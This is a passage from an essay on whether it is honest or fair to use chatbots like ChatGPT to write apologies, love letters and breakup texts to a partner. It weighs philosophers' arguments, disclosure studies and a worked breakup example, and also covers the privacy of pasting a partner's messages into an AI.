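- **Jamie doesn't care enough.** But someone who is insecure about their writing may use ChatGPT precisely because the relationship matters to them.

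Battisti's own explanation starts from the difference between mowing the lawn and comforting someone. If a man who has promised to mow the lawn pays a gardener to do it, he has kept his promise, because all that matters is that the grass gets cut. But if his partner is grieving for her sister and he pays a psychologist to comfort her, he has failed her, even if the psychologist does it better, because she wants comfort from him. Battisti argues that a partner must also apologize and settle quarrels personally.

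In Kia's eyes, an apology is Jamie's own only if Jamie did the thinking and feeling that produced it and it fits the person Kia has come to know. ChatGPT's messages don't fit that person if Jamie could never have written anything like them. Giving ChatGPT all of Jamie's old texts to imitate might solve that, but Jamie still wouldn't have worked out what to say. Kia is trying to judge whether the trust between them has survived, and ChatGPT's messages are poor evidence of that.

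The second condition allows people to change. Battisti's example is a shy man who takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. His partner can still recognize him because he changed gradually and for his own reasons.

Writing a love letter yourself may not be enough to make it honest. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) imagines someone who writes a letter to one partner, breaks up, and sends the same letter to a new one.

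### How each side can answer the other

Someone defending the use of AI-written messages could point out that Jamie decided to make peace, read every reply and chose to send it, whereas the man who hired a psychologist did none of the comforting. Battisti agrees that the cases differ and that using AI is a matter of degree. Correcting grammar is different from generating a message, and translation could even strengthen the relationship of a couple who don't share a first language. Jamie could also talk to ChatGPT beforehand to understand the quarrel better, as long as it asked questions instead of supplying the answers.

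Defenders could also say that people have always asked friends what to write. Battisti replies that a friend who dictates an apology raises the same problem. AI makes the problem more serious because it is always available and unlikely to refuse, while a friend might be busy or tell Jamie to write the apology without help.

I find a different objection stronger. Battisti accepts that couples' reasonable expectations determine which tasks each partner must do personally. If so, a couple could remove the obligation to write at least some messages themselves by agreeing in advance that AI may draft them. Admitting the AI use after the apology wouldn't remove that obligation, because Kia never agreed to let AI draft it.

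If Kia is unhappy after an open admission, that also doesn't show that Jamie was dishonest. A man who openly sends a psychologist to comfort his wife lets her down without deceiving her. Likewise, if Ben admits that ChatGPT wrote his apology, Nora may still feel that he hasn't really apologized.

The functions of an apology help explain why. In *Bullshit chatbot apologies*, a paper about chatbots apologizing for their own mistakes, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz list three: expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust. Ben can take responsibility in someone else's words if he accepts what they say and gives Nora a say over the account. Showing remorse is harder because the words are much of the evidence for it.

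According to StudyFinds' *AI Flirting Tools On Dating Apps Can Weaken Emotional Skills* (2026), the philosophers Ten-Herng Lai and Alfred Archer argue that people learn what they value partly by putting their feelings into words. This is a problem for anyone who separates the feeling from the words. If Ben asks an AI to write an apology before he has worked out what he is sorry for, he may not know whether he means it. When he edits the draft, he would catch feelings he clearly doesn't have, but polished wording might also persuade him that he has the feelings it describes.

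Lai and Archer are less worried about people who use AI to ask better questions about their feelings. Their argument is philosophical, and the experiments they cite are about thinking, such as one in which consultants wrote weaker reports when they used AI for a task it was bad at. One of the accounts that Wang and Luppi collected supports the more hopeful part of the argument. A Reddit user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they typed it out and ChatGPT asked them a question.

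### A third party only one partner knows about

Wang and Luppi studied 131 public accounts from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 articles and essays. Of these, 62 came from people who had used AI to write to a partner or interpret a partner's messages, and 26 came from people on the receiving end. The rest were commentary, satire and advertising.

The researchers use the term "articulation labor" for the work of turning a feeling into words that a partner can take in. Nobody can feel remorse on Ben's behalf, but a friend or a chatbot can do this work for him. If Ben doesn't mention the help, the couple become what Wang and Luppi call a "covert triad". Nora thinks only the two of them are talking, while Ben knows that something else is helping to shape what he says.

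AI becomes a third party in this sense when it interprets the partner, weighs up the situation and suggests what to say and why. A spelling checker does none of this. By this test, advice can matter more than wording. If ChatGPT told Ben that Nora was really upset about his brother and he then wrote every word himself, it would still have influenced the conversation more than a tool that fixed his commas. A couples therapist also interprets and advises, but both partners know the therapist is there.

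Learning that an AI wrote a partner's words can change how someone sees months of messages. One woman found out that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her, and his apologies over several months. In the most popular reply on Reddit, the commenter objected mainly to the lying. Printed cards might not have bothered her, but she had believed these words were his. Another person had opened up to a man about their feelings and felt "tricked and betrayed" to learn that AI had generated his replies.

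One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but after the difficult conversations that followed, she decided it meant that "he cared". Another couple kept having the same argument about chores, so they turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate each side to the other. Neither had anything to disclose, since both were using it, and the woman said it helped because "neither of us had to be the bad guy".

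Negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones, but the sample overrepresents hidden and disputed use. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and someone whose partner didn't mind has little reason to post about it. The accounts therefore help explain why people object, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

Telling a partner about the AI's help may solve only part of the problem. Wang and Luppi cite a 2026 study by Fan, Liu and Pan in which greater AI involvement made intimate messages seem less authentic. A brief admission by the sender only partly made up for this. The finding fits Battisti's claim that Kia could have a complaint even if Jamie was open about using ChatGPT.

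### Readers want to know more than writers want to tell

Most people prefer others to be open about using AI to communicate, according to Setionago. Writers seem less sure that they need to disclose it. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 US adults to imagine either reading or writing a text produced with AI help. Each person considered one situation and said whether the writer needed to disclose the help.

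Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying yes. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. As a hypothetical example, if 60 out of 100 readers said yes, their odds would be 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The writers' odds would then be about 0.3, so about 23 out of 100 writers would say yes.

This large gap applies when the writer gave the AI little direction. Judging from the paper's coefficients, it almost disappears when the writer steered the AI toward a specific goal and nothing else changes, with writers' odds only about 5% lower than readers'. Readers thought disclosure mattered more when the AI had taken the lead, while writers leaned slightly the other way. If the same is true of couples, Nora would most want to know when Ben saw least need to tell her, such as when he pasted in her text and sent whatever the AI wrote.

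People also thought disclosure was more necessary when the writer had made few changes to the AI's text, or couldn't have written something similar alone. The second result complicates the case for sending a partner AI-written words, because it applies to many people with dyslexia or a weak grasp of the language. They have the best reasons for using AI, but perhaps also more reason to mention it. Their reason is easy to explain, and a spouse probably knows about the difficulty already.

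The study used texts such as job applications, tutorials and stories, so the size of the gap may be different for personal messages. The writer's effort had no clear effect on whether people wanted disclosure, but it could matter more in an apology, where recipients treat effort as a sign of sincerity.

Guilt doesn't necessarily make people confess to their partners. The artist Olivia Tai set up a confession box for secrets about AI, and ABC News reports that the notes included "I had AI write my breakup text" and "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend." The writers confessed to a stranger, perhaps because telling their partners would have worse consequences. Senders can usually avoid the disclosure penalty by not admitting that they used AI.

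Sarah Newman of Harvard University's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, suggests a test for wedding vows: if you wouldn't be comfortable telling your partner that you used AI, don't use it. This would catch a lot of deception, but it depends on the sender's conscience. One man might be embarrassed to admit he needed help with spelling, though he has done nothing wrong, while another might be comfortable because he doesn't care what his wife thinks. It is safer to ask whether the partner would see the message differently if they knew about the AI. If Nora would, Ben should tell her what the AI did or write the apology himself.

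### Breakup texts

A breakup text has a different purpose from an apology. The recipient needs to know that the relationship is over, and they can learn that even if an AI wrote the text. But they may also want to know why, and kind wording can hide the reason.

*Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people about a relationship that had ended within the past three years. Twelve discussed a romance and nine a close friendship. The researchers recruited them through posters and online channels at the University of Washington and interviewed them in late 2023. When talking about AI, participants mostly speculated about how it might help, so the interviews are better evidence of what people want than of what chatbots do.

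Participants wanted to be both clear and kind, but had often managed only one. One had talked with a partner until three in the morning about what wasn't going well, and wished they had said at the start that they wanted to break up. Another said it in the first sentence or so, and the partner began crying hard. Others regretted sounding blunt or rude. Several hoped AI could help them be direct without being cold.

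Others didn't want that help. One said the words she chose while writing were "the most honest words for me". Another wanted to say it in their own way, even though it was difficult. Fu and colleagues warn that relying too much on AI could lead people to fake their emotions.

In an invented example, Grace is leaving Sam because he mocks her in front of their friends. She asks a chatbot for a kind breakup text, and it writes, "I need to focus on myself right now. You deserve someone who can give you their whole heart. I'll always treasure our time together."

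The draft replaces her reason with a false one. "Right now" also suggests that she might come back, so Sam may wait for her or offer to give her more space. The last sentence could be false too. Lai and Archer give a similar example of a breakup text in which the sender thanks a partner for their time together but mostly regrets it. Grace could also miss a chance to understand what went wrong if she sends the draft without thinking.

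She could instead write, "I'm ending our relationship, and I won't change my mind. You've mocked me in front of our friends too many times. I know this will hurt, and I'm sorry about that." This is still gentle, and Sam can tell that the relationship is over.

But Grace may not owe Sam the reason. The research on filmed couples supports directness when someone wants a partner to change, but she no longer wants anything from him. Some reasons, such as no longer finding someone attractive, can hurt that person without giving them anything useful to do. Explaining might also start another argument. If she doesn't want to explain, she can leave out the reason without inventing another by writing, "I'm ending our relationship, and I'd rather not go into why."

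The case for telling him is that he might treat his next partner better, and wouldn't have to guess. One of Fu and colleagues' participants said that a friend cutting off contact left them alone with a mix of anger, sadness and "a bit of self-hate". A vague but affectionate message could leave someone just as confused.

Safety comes before any duty to explain. One participant needed to break up by text because talking in person felt more physically threatening, but felt guilty about not doing it face to face. Someone in that position can reasonably send whatever message gets them out safely, even one that hides the reason.

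### The other person's messages

A sender who pastes a conversation into a chatbot also shares what the other person wrote. Two of Fu and colleagues' participants said they would feel uncomfortable doing this without permission, and one explained that "it's also their texts". Another feared that a company could build a profile from everything a person says when they are most vulnerable. That participant was worried about their own words and could decide what to type, but a partner can't decide which of their messages the sender pastes in.

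People sometimes give an AI far more than a single text. Wang and Luppi describe an essay by a woman who uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship and asked ChatGPT to assess how the couple communicated. ChatGPT said her boyfriend was the better communicator, but that praise doesn't make up for sharing years of his private messages if he hadn't agreed.

Battisti considers the argument that a chatbot might protect Kia's privacy better than Jamie's friends would. This is partly right, since ChatGPT won't bring up the quarrel with people they know. But a friend doesn't usually keep a written copy of everything Kia said, and Kia can at least ask the friend to keep quiet. Which is worse for her privacy depends on what the messages contain, who might see them and what the company does with its records.

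Sharing less also has a drawback, because the chatbot would then have only Ben's account. If he does paste in Nora's texts, he could remove names and leave out anything about her health or family that is unrelated to the loan.

Couples who use SpeakSoftly avoid part of this problem because both partners agree to let the app read their messages. Ben could ask Nora for the same permission, though she is unlikely to welcome the question during a fight. Asking on an ordinary evening would be easier, and he could also ask whether she would want to know that an apology came from a chatbot.
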